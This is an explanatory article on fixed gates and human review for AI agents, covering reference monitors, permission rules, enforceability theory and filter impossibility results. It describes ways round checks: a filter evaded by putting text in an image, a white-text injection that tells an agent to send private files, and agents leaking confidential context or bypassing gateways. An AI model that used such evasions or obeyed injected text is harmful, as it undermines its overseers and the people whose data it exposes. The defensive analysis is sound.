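# Fixed gates on AI systems, and how they compare with human review

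## What a gate is and what human review is

A gate on an AI system is a check on a path that data, updates or actions must take. Somebody writes its rule beforehand, and software applies the rule to each case and returns one of three verdicts: allow, block, or ask a person. In human review, a person looks at a particular case and decides whether it may go ahead, or looks at it later and decides whether to undo it. Both gates and reviewers can make a false block, which stops something that should have gone ahead, or a miss, which lets through something that should have been stopped.

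AI systems now act as well as answer, so how far a gate can replace a human reviewer has become a practical question. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send an email, change a file or cancel a booking. To use a tool, the model makes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the details. The software around the model receives the request and then carries it out, and a check can take place between those two steps.

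### Origins in computer security

The idea is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no commercial system was secure against a malicious user with a legitimate account. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

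Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory. But the operating system suspended that check while it handled input and output for the user, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself counted as the mechanism, the mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to test completely.

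In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the "every time" requirement complete mediation and listed it among their design principles. The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. With AI systems, there are new ways to get around this requirement. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), Bhattarai and Vu describe a filter that blocks dangerous requests in text. An attacker evades it by writing the request into an image and attaching a harmless message, so the filter never receives the words it would have blocked.

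### The parts of a gate

A full description of a gate covers where it is placed, which facts it reads, what rule it applies to them, which verdicts it can return, what happens when the check itself fails, what gets logged, and who may change the rule.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud services, gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, and only for refunds of 500 dollars or less. Cedar is a language for writing such requirements as enforceable rules. Each rule specifies who makes the request, which operation they want, on which resource and under what conditions. The rule in the example permits the call when the username is John and the amount is below 500, so it does not permit a refund of exactly 500 dollars, which the requirement allows. The slip is trivial in a teaching example, but similar slips happen when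 people turn sentences into conditions, and the software will enforce the condition as written.

The check in this case happens at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS stresses that the gateway is outside the agent's own code, so the check works the same way however the agent was built. The check covers only calls that pass through the gateway. If the agent can reach the refund system by another route, complete mediation has failed, and the rule can't stop those calls, whatever its wording.

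Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, give a more formal account of a similar gate. Agentao is a runtime, the software that surrounds a language model and carries out its requests. Each rule in it has three conditions and an outcome. One condition concerns the tool's name, another its arguments (the details filled into the call), and another the current state of the system. For a rule r, a proposed call p and a state Σ,

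match(r, p, Σ) = q_n(name of p) ∧ q_a(arguments of p) ∧ q_s(Σ),

where ∧ means "and". A refund rule might require that the tool is "refund", that the amount is below 500 and that the shop has not yet refunded the order. If all three hold, the gate returns the rule's outcome, which is allow, prompt or deny. "Prompt" is the verdict ask under another name.

More than one rule can match the same call, so the result depends on the order in which the software checks them. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Docker's software for running AI agents checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose an administrator allows all commands of the version-control program git but lists "git push", which publishes code, under ask. Claude Code asks the user before each push, while Docker's software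 matches the allow rule first and lets the push go ahead. An administrator who moved these lists from Claude Code to Docker would lose the confirmation step without seeing an error message.

A gate also has to handle calls that no rule mentions. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to base access on permission, so that these calls stay blocked. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to produce a refusal, which somebody complains about, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes tends to let something through without anyone noticing in normal use.

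How a gate handles a breakdown is separate from how it handles a case that no rule covers. A gate fails open if cases go ahead when the check itself stops working, and it fails closed if they stop. If a shop's order database goes down, a refund gate that fails open pays every request, and one that fails closed pays none until the database returns. Agentao fails closed on malformed calls and unknown tools, but the last step of its published decision procedure allows any well-formed call that no rule matches, unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation. A gate described as "fail-closed" may therefore still allow cases that its rules don't cover.

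The log is mostly useful to people who investigate calls later. Jin and colleagues require it to record the verdict for every attempted call and, for each call that runs, its start and its end, in that order. An investigator can then tell a call that the gate allowed from one that the gate never checked.

The University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code that users cannot re-allow what a centrally managed rule denies. Developers can also add their own checks. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer's check can deny a call, but if it allows the call, the software still applies the ordinary deny and ask rules. Add-ons in Agentao can likewise deny a call or turn an allow into a question. In both systems, an added check can tighten the gate much more easily than it can loosen it. None of this helps if the agent can edit the file that holds the rules, so Anderson's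 tampering requirement applies here too.

### The four places where gates stand

A gate on **training data** controls which documents a model learns from. A gate on **model updates** controls whether a new version replaces the one in use. A gate on **information** controls what can enter or leave a running system, including its memory. A gate on **actions or decisions** controls whether a tool call, a payment or a refusal of credit takes effect.

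*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses a different division, with eight layers that run from source data through retrieval, memory and tools to action and the new data it creates. It also distinguishes access control, which determines what a system may read, from action control, which determines what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it acts. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer's order history but not to cancel the orders.

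The places differ in how much time a check has and how much harm an error does. A company replaces a model perhaps every few weeks, so an update gate can run tests for hours, but a miss affects every user at once. An action gate may have milliseconds, and a miss may cost one refund. A miss at the training stage can be the hardest to trace, because by the time anyone notices odd behaviour, the document's effect on the model's parameters is mixed with that of millions of others.

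Information gates are perhaps the least familiar. Bhattarai and Vu imagine an agent that works for a research group. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent stores her preferred methods in a shared memory. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises that memory and reveals her unpublished work, even though no tool call was improper. They propose labelling each item, for example as "untrusted", "internal" or "confidential", and comparing the label with the destination before the item moves.

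### Kinds of check

Most gates combine a few simple kinds of check. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of check | Example | What the gate needs besides the case itself |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A refund request must contain an order number and a positive amount | Nothing |
| List membership | The agent may email only addresses on the shop's customer list | A current list |
| Numeric threshold | A refund must be below 500 dollars | A number that somebody has chosen |
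| Cumulative limit | One customer's refunds must stay below 1,000 dollars a year | A running total |
| Provenance | A training document must carry a record of its publisher and licence | An origin record that the document's author cannot forge |
| Precondition on current state | The order must show as paid and not yet refunded | Live access to the order database |
| Comparison with the previous version | A new model must answer at least as many test questions correctly as the old one | The old model's results on the same test |
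| Required sign-off | A new model goes live only after a named engineer approves it | Proof of who signed |

A format check needs only the request itself. The others depend on information outside the request, and each can fail because of it. The list may be out of date, or two refund requests may arrive in the same second and both pass because the order hasn't been refunded yet. The threshold alone also lets an agent issue ten refunds of 499 dollars each, which only the running total catches.

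Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from. It needs particular care with language models because a document can contain a line that appears to come from the system's owner. Bhattarai and Vu therefore require a trusted component outside the model to attach and verify the record, since whoever writes the text can forge any record inside it.

### A refund, by gate and by reviewer

For example, a shop might use an AI agent for customer service. The shop's gate blocks a refund if the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it. It allows a refund below 500 dollars if the courier delivered the goods within the last 30 days and the customer's refunds this year stay below 1,000 dollars. In all other cases, it returns "ask".

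A customer writes that her espresso machine leaks and that she wants her 340 dollars back. The agent finds the order and writes a tool call with the order number, the amount and the reason "defective". The gate then looks up the facts. The order is hers, she has paid, there is no earlier refund on it, and her total for the year is small. But the courier delivered the machine 33 days ago, so the allow rule doesn't apply. The gate returns the verdict "ask" and logs the facts and the rule that matched. All of this takes a fraction of a second, and any other customer with the same facts on file would get the same verdict.

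The gate now escalates the case, meaning that it passes the case to a human reviewer instead of deciding it. The reviewer sees the proposed refund and the missed deadline, and he opens the correspondence. On day 12 the customer had already reported the leak, and the shop had asked her to wait for a new seal, which never came. He approves the refund. No field that the gate reads contained the shop's promise of a new seal. This first case needed a person, but the shop could now add a field for open complaints so that the gate would decide the next such case correctly.

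If the customer instead asks on day 29, and the machine leaks because she dropped it, as she admits in her second message, the gate allows the refund at once. A reviewer who read the messages would stop it, but he might not read them on his two-hundredth refund of the day. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many routine requests, weakens the advantage he has over the gate.

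### Instructions, fixed gates and learned gates

The shop could also have told the model, in the text it receives before each conversation, to refund no more than 500 dollars. That instruction is not a gate, because the model might misread it or give in to a persuasive customer, and nothing would then block the excessive refund. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where written instructions influence what the model attempts and the surrounding software enforces the permission rules. AWS lets an administrator write the refund limit as an English sentence, which its service converts into a Cedar rule. Only the Cedar rule is enforced, and AWS advises administrators to check that it matches what they meant.

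Bhattarai and Vu explain that instructions are unreliable against an attacker because a language model processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's document through the same mechanism, as one stream of text. In their example, a researcher asks an agent to summarise some papers, one of which contains instructions in white text on a white background to read private files and send them away. In their proposed design, the model suggests an action from a finite list of types, a separate program that is not a language model decides whether to authorise it, and a trusted component executes authorised actions. The model may still suggest something terrible, but persuasive wording has no effect on the program's decision.

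That program is a fixed gate, also called a static gate, because its rule does not change with the case or with experience. In a learned gate, the verdict comes from a trained model, such as a classifier that estimates how likely a message is to be fraudulent. The classifier's parameters may also stay the same for months, but a learned gate has no explicit rule that a person can read before the case arrives. "Block if the fraud score exceeds 0.9" looks like a numeric threshold from the table, but it is also a learned gate, because the score comes from a model and includes the model's errors.

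People build learned gates because they can respond to things that nobody knows how to write down as a condition. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a learned gate that judges only by content cannot give a guarantee, because an attacker writes in the same medium that the classifier reads and can search for wording that crosses its boundary. Their proof sketch shows only that some such wording exists with a non-zero chance of success. They do not estimate how often attacks succeed, and they accept that learned filters reduce attacks in practice. The guarantee they claim for the fixed gate covers only actions that the policy forbids, so a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

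### Forms of human review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. By this definition, a person who notices an error by chance is not overseeing the system. An organisation has to assign someone the task and give them enough understanding to recognise problems and enough power to act on them. European law requires this general kind of oversight for high-risk systems, but the forms it can take differ considerably in what the person sees.

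In human-in-the-loop review, nothing goes ahead until a person approves the case. The reviewer sees the proposed action and whatever background the screen shows, but not the result, because the action has not been taken yet.

Review by exception lets most cases run without a person. With escalation, the reviewer sees the cases that a gate has flagged and why it flagged them. The reviewer never sees the cases the gate misses, so few escalations may mean either that there are few problems or that the rule is wrong. With human-on-the-loop monitoring, a person watches the system at work, often through a dashboard or alarms, and may step in. This person can in principle notice a problem that no rule covers, but the system doesn't wait for approval, so an agent that issues forty refunds a minute will have issued many before anyone stops it.

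Review after the fact uses logs, complaints and outcomes. The reviewer can see whether the refund was a mistake, which nobody could know beforehand, and can spot patterns across cases, such as one address that collects refunds under nine names. Money may be recoverable, but a confidential email cannot be recalled once sent. Because review cannot always undo the harm, much of its value lies in improving the next version of the rule. Gaube and colleagues give hospital examples of these different time scales: a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, while a system designer tracks the tool's errors over many patients and eventually retrains it.

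Researchers use the terms "control" and "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that work before or during the act, and use "oversight" for later review and for governance. On their terms, the radiologist who corrects a report before anyone relies on it exercises control, while Gaube and colleagues call the same thing real-time oversight. Manheim and Homewood's distinction is useful because it shows that control needs either limits defined beforehand, which gates supply, or a person's judgment on the spot, which reviewers supply. Where a system's limits are incomplete, it has to rely on the reviewer.

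In practice, gates and human review overlap. When a gate returns "ask", a person makes the decision. A reviewer who tells the software to approve every refund under 50 dollars from now on has written a gate. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has a word for a mixture of the two, "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that thereby creates an occasion for human judgment. The boundary of the system is also partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with a quality inspector at the end. A manager can document the same line as an automatic process under outside oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop.

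The overlap also means that a person can be involved without exercising judgment. Manheim and Homewood point to jobs in which someone approves a decision that a computer has already made, following instructions that specify when to object. If the refund reviewer must follow instructions to reject every request after day 30, the customer with the leaking machine waits longer for the same answer a fixed gate would have given her.

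## Theory: which rules a fixed gate can enforce

The refund gate can fully check each of its conditions at the moment of the call. This isn't possible for some other reasonable rules. A shop may want every complaint to get an answer, but no single tool call breaks that rule, so a gate has nothing to block. Computer scientists worked out much of the boundary between rules a gate can and can't enforce before anyone built AI agents, and many of their results also apply to agents.

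### Rules that a run breaks at a definite point

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Anderson's reference monitor and firewalls are examples. Such a monitor has access to the steps so far and the next one, but not to later steps or to what the program would have done with different inputs.

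This restricts what the monitor can enforce. A policy has to be a test that each run (everything the program does from start to finish) passes or fails on its own, without reference to other runs. A run that has broken the policy must stay in breach whatever happens next, because the monitor can't overlook a breach in the hope that a later step will repair it. The breach must also come after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act. Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. With σ for a run and σ[1..i] for its first i steps, P is a safety property if

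σ breaks P ⟹ for some i, every possible continuation of σ[1..i] breaks P.

"Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with harm. "Never print the letter q" is a safety property, but "answer every complaint eventually" is not, because an unanswered complaint may still be answered later.

A safety property can depend on history. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first read switches it to the second state, where it blocks any attempt to send. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes the same pattern in AI agents. A database read is harmless by itself, but an external email after the read may leak data. The paper points out that ordinary permission lists can't express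 this rule, because they treat a call the same way whatever came before it. A gate can enforce the rule with one bit of memory that records whether the read has happened.

Schneider classifies access control as a safety property, because a forbidden access happens at a definite step. Availability, meaning that nobody waits forever for a resource, is not a safety property, because any wait so far might still end. Adding a time limit, such as 30 seconds, makes it one, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. So a policy must be a safety property for a monitor to enforce it, but not every safety property is enforceable.

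Gates are much better at enforcing prohibitions than duties. In his example from commerce, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery because it can't prevent the program from doing nothing.

When a monitor cannot enforce a policy, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one that implies it. The stricter policy also forbids harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids every run. Schneider also warns that the rule about sending works only if its definition of "send" includes every way a program can send a message. There may be many, some of them obscure.

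### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors can only let a step through or stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed the edit automaton, a more powerful monitor that can also suppress an action and insert it later. The program carries on as if the action had happened, and the monitor releases everything it held back once the sequence turns out to be legal. Databases similarly keep changes provisional until the whole transaction is complete.

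Suppose a program that takes any action must eventually run an audit. If it has made ten changes to the accounts without an audit, it is in breach, but it can still comply by running one. A monitor that can only stop the program must either stop it at the first change or risk the audit never happening. An edit automaton holds the changes back until the program runs the audit, so they never take effect without one.

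Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether a finite run is legal and that doing nothing is legal. A policy is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the audit rule. Some policies are not, such as the rule that a program must eventually close each file it opens. A program can obey this rule by always opening the next file before it closes the previous one. Some file is then always open, so the monitor would never reach a legal point at which to release anything.

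The paper uses two criteria for a good monitor. It should be **sound**, letting out only runs that obey the policy, and **transparent**, preserving runs that already obey it. For a gate, soundness means no misses and transparency means no false blocks. A monitor that blocks everything is usually sound but useless, because it isn't transparent.

For AI agents, the main limitation is that a monitor can hold back an action only if nobody outside the system has to react to it. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't wait to see how a program handles the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. A monitor can easily hold back a programming agent's changes to a private copy of some code, but payments and emails often have to go out before the agent can sensibly take its next step.

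### Ray's theorem for AI agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what a gate can still enforce when actions take effect immediately and nobody can undo them. In this model, the gate uses the record of actions that went through to decide whether to allow, block or replace each proposed action before it takes effect. A gate is sound if the actions that go through never break the policy, whatever stream of actions is proposed. It is transparent if it changes nothing at any step when the proposed stream obeys the policy, so it may not delay an action either.

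The theorem needs some notation. P is a policy that at least one run can satisfy, and Good(P) is the set of finite action sequences that have not yet broken it. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that the gate can look up and trust, and T is the kind of test it can apply to its data, such as comparing an amount with a limit. RA[T; Π] contains the sets of sequences that a simple machine with a few storage registers and some counters can recognise using those tests and facts. Ray proves that

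a gate of this kind can enforce P ⟺ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

A fixed gate can enforce a rule both soundly and transparently if and only if any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, and the gate's memory, tests and trusted facts are enough to recognise that point.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take the sequence out of Good(P). The other direction assumes that P is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run in which every beginning could still turn into a permitted run. A transparent gate has to allow each action in this run, because that action might belong to a permitted run. It therefore allows the whole forbidden run, so it isn't sound.

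A daily transfer cap shows the recipe at work. Ray's rule limits what an agent may send to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and it allows a transfer of v only if spent + v ≤ c, where c is the cap. With a cap of 1,000 dollars, four proposals to the same recipient on the same day go as follows:

| Proposed transfer | Spent so far | Total if allowed | Verdict |
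|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | Allow |
| 500 | 400 | 900 | Allow |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | Block |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Allow |

No money moved in the blocked transfer, so it doesn't count towards the total, and the last 100 dollars can still go out. The gate needs a clock that the agent can't change, or the agent could start a new day at any time. The rule also covers only what is written in it, so an agent that sends 1,000 dollars to each of fifty recipients stays within the cap.

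A gate that can only allow or block a payment cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", because it must decide before anyone can know whether the confirmation will arrive. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have obeyed the rule. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money is already gone. Ray notes that an edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but this works only if the payment can wait and the supplier will confirm before receiving the money.

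When a gate can't enforce a rule, an administrator can often find a similar one that it can. "No new payment to a supplier who has not confirmed the last one" is a safety property, and it leaves at most one unconfirmed payment per supplier. A gate can't enforce a 24-hour deadline for confirmation, because of Schneider's problem with the clock. The software can detect that the deadline has passed and alert someone, but it can't make the confirmation arrive. A person can telephone the supplier, but a reviewer who only approves or rejects payments beforehand has to decide before the confirmation exists, just as the gate does.

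Ray's results on escalation don't show how much such a person adds, because they apply only if the person always returns an action that keeps the run within the policy. Ray makes no claim about people who make mistakes.

Administrators also cannot check everything about a set of rules before using it. For example, they might want a tool that reports whether the rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question in every case if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can answer it if the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, subject to some further restrictions on how the rules interact. Transfer caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" all fit this simpler class, so it is worth keeping rules in it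 where possible.

### Violations that appear only across runs

Some rules can't be tested on one run. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when she is free or busy. The assistant's offer may depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why another slot is busy.

Suppose that slots 10 and 11 are both free. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot elsewhere in the user's calendar contains an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it contains a confidential interview. The assistant only offers free slots and never mentions the interview. But its choice depends on information the user didn't authorise it to use, and a colleague who knew its habits could learn something about the busy slot from the offer.

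The rule therefore concerns pairs of runs. For any two runs t and t′,

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⟹ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the task and other ordinary input, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, such as the full calendar in this example. D extracts the part of that context that the purpose authorises, the pattern of free and busy slots. On the right, obs(t) is what the assistant discloses, and α extracts the part that matters for the policy, such as which slots it offers. If two runs agree on everything the assistant may use, they must also agree on that part of what it discloses.

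Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. Any run agrees with itself, so a run considered alone always satisfies the rule, and flagging it would be a false alarm. Schneider had already observed that his monitors can't enforce rules about information flow, because compliance depends on what other runs would have done. Pandey and colleagues present their theorem as an application of such classical results to AI agents.

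This limit applies only to gates that raise no false alarms, and few practical gates meet that condition. A gate that raises some false alarms can catch these violations. For example, it could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but that would also stop most of the harmless offers. The other ways to detect the violation are to compare runs while the system operates or to audit it later using runs from different contexts.

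Prevention is easier in this example. Pandey and colleagues note that if the assistant produces its offer from the free-or-busy pattern alone, the offer can't depend on anything else. A fixed gate on information can remove the reasons before the assistant reads the calendar. This can prevent a violation that a gate on the assistant's actions couldn't detect without false alarms, but it also prevents the assistant from using the reasons legitimately.

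A human reviewer who sees one run at a time has the same limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides, so it applies to people as well as programs. In their survey of safeguards, Pandey and colleagues put human approval of each tool call at the lowest level of observation, because the person sees only the current action. Showing the reviewer the whole calendar wouldn't remove the limit. He would see the interview and the offer of slot 11, but not whether the assistant would have offered slot 11 without the interview. If the log recorded that the assistant avoided slot 10 because of the interview, he would have good grounds to object, but he would be inferring something about a run he hadn't seen.

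A person who reads many logs can compare runs, but two real logs will rarely match in everything except the hidden reason. An auditor could get a better comparison by running the assistant on two copies of one calendar that differ only in that reason. In a test with nine language models as judges, eight approved every step of the scheduling runs in all 30 trials, and the ninth objected in 3. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the pair every time and the other did so in 17 trials. The scenarios were synthetic, but the result suggests that the judges had missed the problem mainly because they could not see the second run.

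A language model may give different answers to the same question by chance, so an auditor has to compare many runs to get even statistical evidence. Someone also has to decide which differences matter. When Pandey and colleagues audited the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, their first analysis reported a leak because the software had counted a word that happened to differ between the two conditions, even though the offered slots were identical. After correcting this, they found no violation in 80 episodes. The theorem establishes what a monitor would miss, but not how often agents behave this way.

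### Rules that need judgment

All of Ray's results so far assume that the gate can look up the relevant facts and trust them. This doesn't hold for a rule such as "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list". The gate can easily check the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal data takes judgment. A fixed gate could search for nine digits in the form of a US Social Security number, but it would miss a number written out in words and would block a part number with the same form. An administrator can lower the score at which a learned gate blocks messages, which makes it miss less personal data but block more harmless messages.

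Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show how good this trade-off can get. If a gate has information I about a case and is allowed to miss a share β of violations, the lowest rate of false blocks it can achieve is written roc_I(β). The best gate blocks cases whose evidence is much more likely to come from a violation than from a compliant action. No combination of classifiers that use the same information can do better. Extra information, such as whether the recipient already holds the data in question, may improve the trade-off, but it doesn't always.

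The same bound applies to a reviewer who has only the gate's information. He may get closer than the software to the best possible trade-off, but he can't beat that trade-off. A reviewer's main advantage may be information the gate lacks, such as the fact that the recipient is the company's new payroll clerk.

The rates alone give a poor idea of what a gate does in practice, because violations are usually rare. Suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations, and that the gate misses 10% of violations and falsely blocks 5% of compliant actions:

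| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliant actions | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All actions | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

The gate catches 9 of the 10 violations, but fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. With q for the share of violations among all actions, β for the miss rate and α for the false-block rate, the share of correct blocks is

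q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α].

If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were violations, the same gate would make 900 correct blocks and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its blocks would be correct. The share of blocks that are correct therefore depends on how common violations are, as well as on the gate's catch and false-block rates. In the original case, the false-block rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct.

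The gate prevents 9 violations but causes about 500 false blocks, so it is worth having if a violation does more than about 55 times as much harm as a false block. That is easily true if the violation would leak a medical file and a false block delays an email by a minute. It is much less clear for small refunds.

The shop could make the gate escalate these 509 cases instead of blocking them. A reviewer would need about eight and a half hours to read them at a minute each. If he approved everything without reading, he would be right in 98% of the cases, which would look excellent in a monthly report, but he would let through all nine violations that the gate had found. A later section covers experiments that measure how reviewers actually perform.

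Repetition makes misses more serious. If an agent attempts a violation H times and the gate misses each attempt independently with probability β, at least one gets through with probability

1 − (1 − β)^H.

If a gate misses 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 65%. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because a gate that catches one may catch the others for the same reason, or an attacker may learn from each refusal.

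A block can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when no gate is present. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. They score the same in a test on recorded actions, because the recordings contain no reactions to blocks. To find out how a gate performs in use, someone has to run the agent with the gate in place.

An administrator can choose the threshold so that the expected share of missed violations stays below a target, if the violations used for calibration resemble those the gate will check. But the method can meet the target by blocking everything, so the guarantee may be worthless in practice. With n known violations, the standard method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), so a target of 5% requires at least 19 of them and a target of 1% at least 99. Ray's main test had only 35, split into two halves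 that were each too small for a 5% target, so the method made every judge block everything. The guarantee also fails if an attacker words violations differently from those used for calibration, unless somebody has established how much the wording can raise the miss rate.

### Filters and computing power

Even with a trade-off between misses and false blocks, a filter could make very few errors of either kind. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a filter must exist for every language model. They consider prompt filters, which control which requests reach the model, and output filters, which control which answers leave it.

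For prompts, they prove that for any source of innocent requests with enough variety, there is a language model and a source of harmful requests such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without using a set amount of computing time. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles, but their security rests on unproved assumptions. The filter's designers may send requests to the model and study its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings when it is in use.

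It is realistic to assume that the filter is much faster than the model, since a filter has to run on every request. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the model, people could use it in place of the model, but would then need some way to make sure that the filter was trustworthy.

Their result for outputs allows the filter more computing time than the model has. They prove that for every language model there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. They again assume that time-lock puzzles exist, and they also assume that neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm directly. They have in mind cases where harm is hard to see in the text, such as a complex business plan that quietly leads a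 company to exclude certain customers.

Both theorems prove that some model defeats the filters, but not that any model in use does. Like Bhattarai and Vu's argument about learned gates, they give no estimate of how often a filter fails. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof about prompts may behave in a contrived way. But they say weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks before, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

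Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that external filters can't achieve safety. If this means that filters are of little use, it goes further than their theorems, which show that nobody can guarantee, for every possible model, that an efficient external filter will catch all harmful text. The theorems don't affect a gate that enforces the transfer cap, because it isn't meant to catch all harmful text. It checks a recipient and an amount, and doesn't have to work out what the model intended. The theorems matter for rules such as "block dangerous requests", where the gate has to judge what a text will lead to. Ball and colleagues don't discuss human reviewers, but a person who reads the same text in a few seconds has no obvious way to avoid a limit on computing time.

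### When it pays to decide in advance

Even where a gate can enforce a rule, the rule may not be worth writing. Lawyers drafting laws face a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislator has decided in advance what the law forbids. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides what it requires after someone has driven. A fixed gate applies rules, while a reviewer who exercises judgment usually applies something closer to a standard.

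*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answer beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because people have to interpret them when they act and courts have to interpret them again afterwards. Working out the answer in advance is therefore worthwhile when thousands of similar cases arise, but wasteful for a case that may never arise.

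Let F be the cost of writing and testing a rule, r the cost of reviewing one case by hand, and g the cost of handling one case with the gate. The rule pays for itself after

n = F / (r − g)

cases. If a rule costs 50,000 dollars, review costs 2 dollars a case and the gate costs almost nothing to run, the break-even point is 25,000 cases. A shop with 100 refund requests a day reaches it in 250 days, and one with 10 requests a day needs almost seven years, by which time it will probably have changed its returns policy and paid for a new rule.

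This calculation understates the gate's cost because it leaves out escalation and errors. If the gate passes a fifth of cases to a reviewer, it costs 40 cents a case on average, and the break-even point rises to 31,250 cases. If the gate also makes one more error per hundred cases than the reviewer would, and each error costs 60 dollars, that adds 60 cents a case and raises the break-even point to 50,000. If each extra error cost 160 dollars or more, the rule would not pay for itself at any number of cases.

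Errors of this kind are common because a rule decides cases that its author hasn't seen. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches conduct that its purpose would permit, which in a gate is a false block, and underinclusive when it lets through conduct that its purpose would forbid, which is a miss. The shop could reduce both by adding conditions, such as a check of the open complaints field that would have helped the customer with the leaking espresso machine, but each condition adds to F. Kaplow separates how detailed a rule or standard is from when somebody decides what it requires, so either can be simple or complex.

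He also considers how people behave before anyone judges them. If they can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act as the law intends than under a standard whose content they learn only later. The same should hold for developers, who can design an agent to stay within a published limit but can only guess what a reviewer will think. But a dishonest customer can also use a published limit to work out exactly how much he can claim without attracting attention.

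The break-even calculation also assumes that the cases are alike enough for one rule to decide them. If the 25,000 cases were of ten kinds and each kind needed its own 50,000-dollar rule, the rules would cost 500,000 dollars, while reviewing every case by hand would still cost 50,000. A shop in that position would do better to write a rule for the most common kind, if it is common enough, and leave the rest to a reviewer.

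## Benchmark tests of gates on agents' actions and decisions

The theory shows which rules a shop's refund gate could enforce, but not how often the agent would try to break them or what it would do after a refusal. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that different systems attempt under the same conditions. To test a gate, they run an agent on the same tasks with and without it and compare the results.

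### The airline test

Several of these tests use τ²-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service conversations. In its airline part, an agent handles 50 tasks, such as booking or cancelling a flight or adding a bag, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent receives the airline's written policy and has tools to read and change a database of reservations. After each task, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the information the task required.

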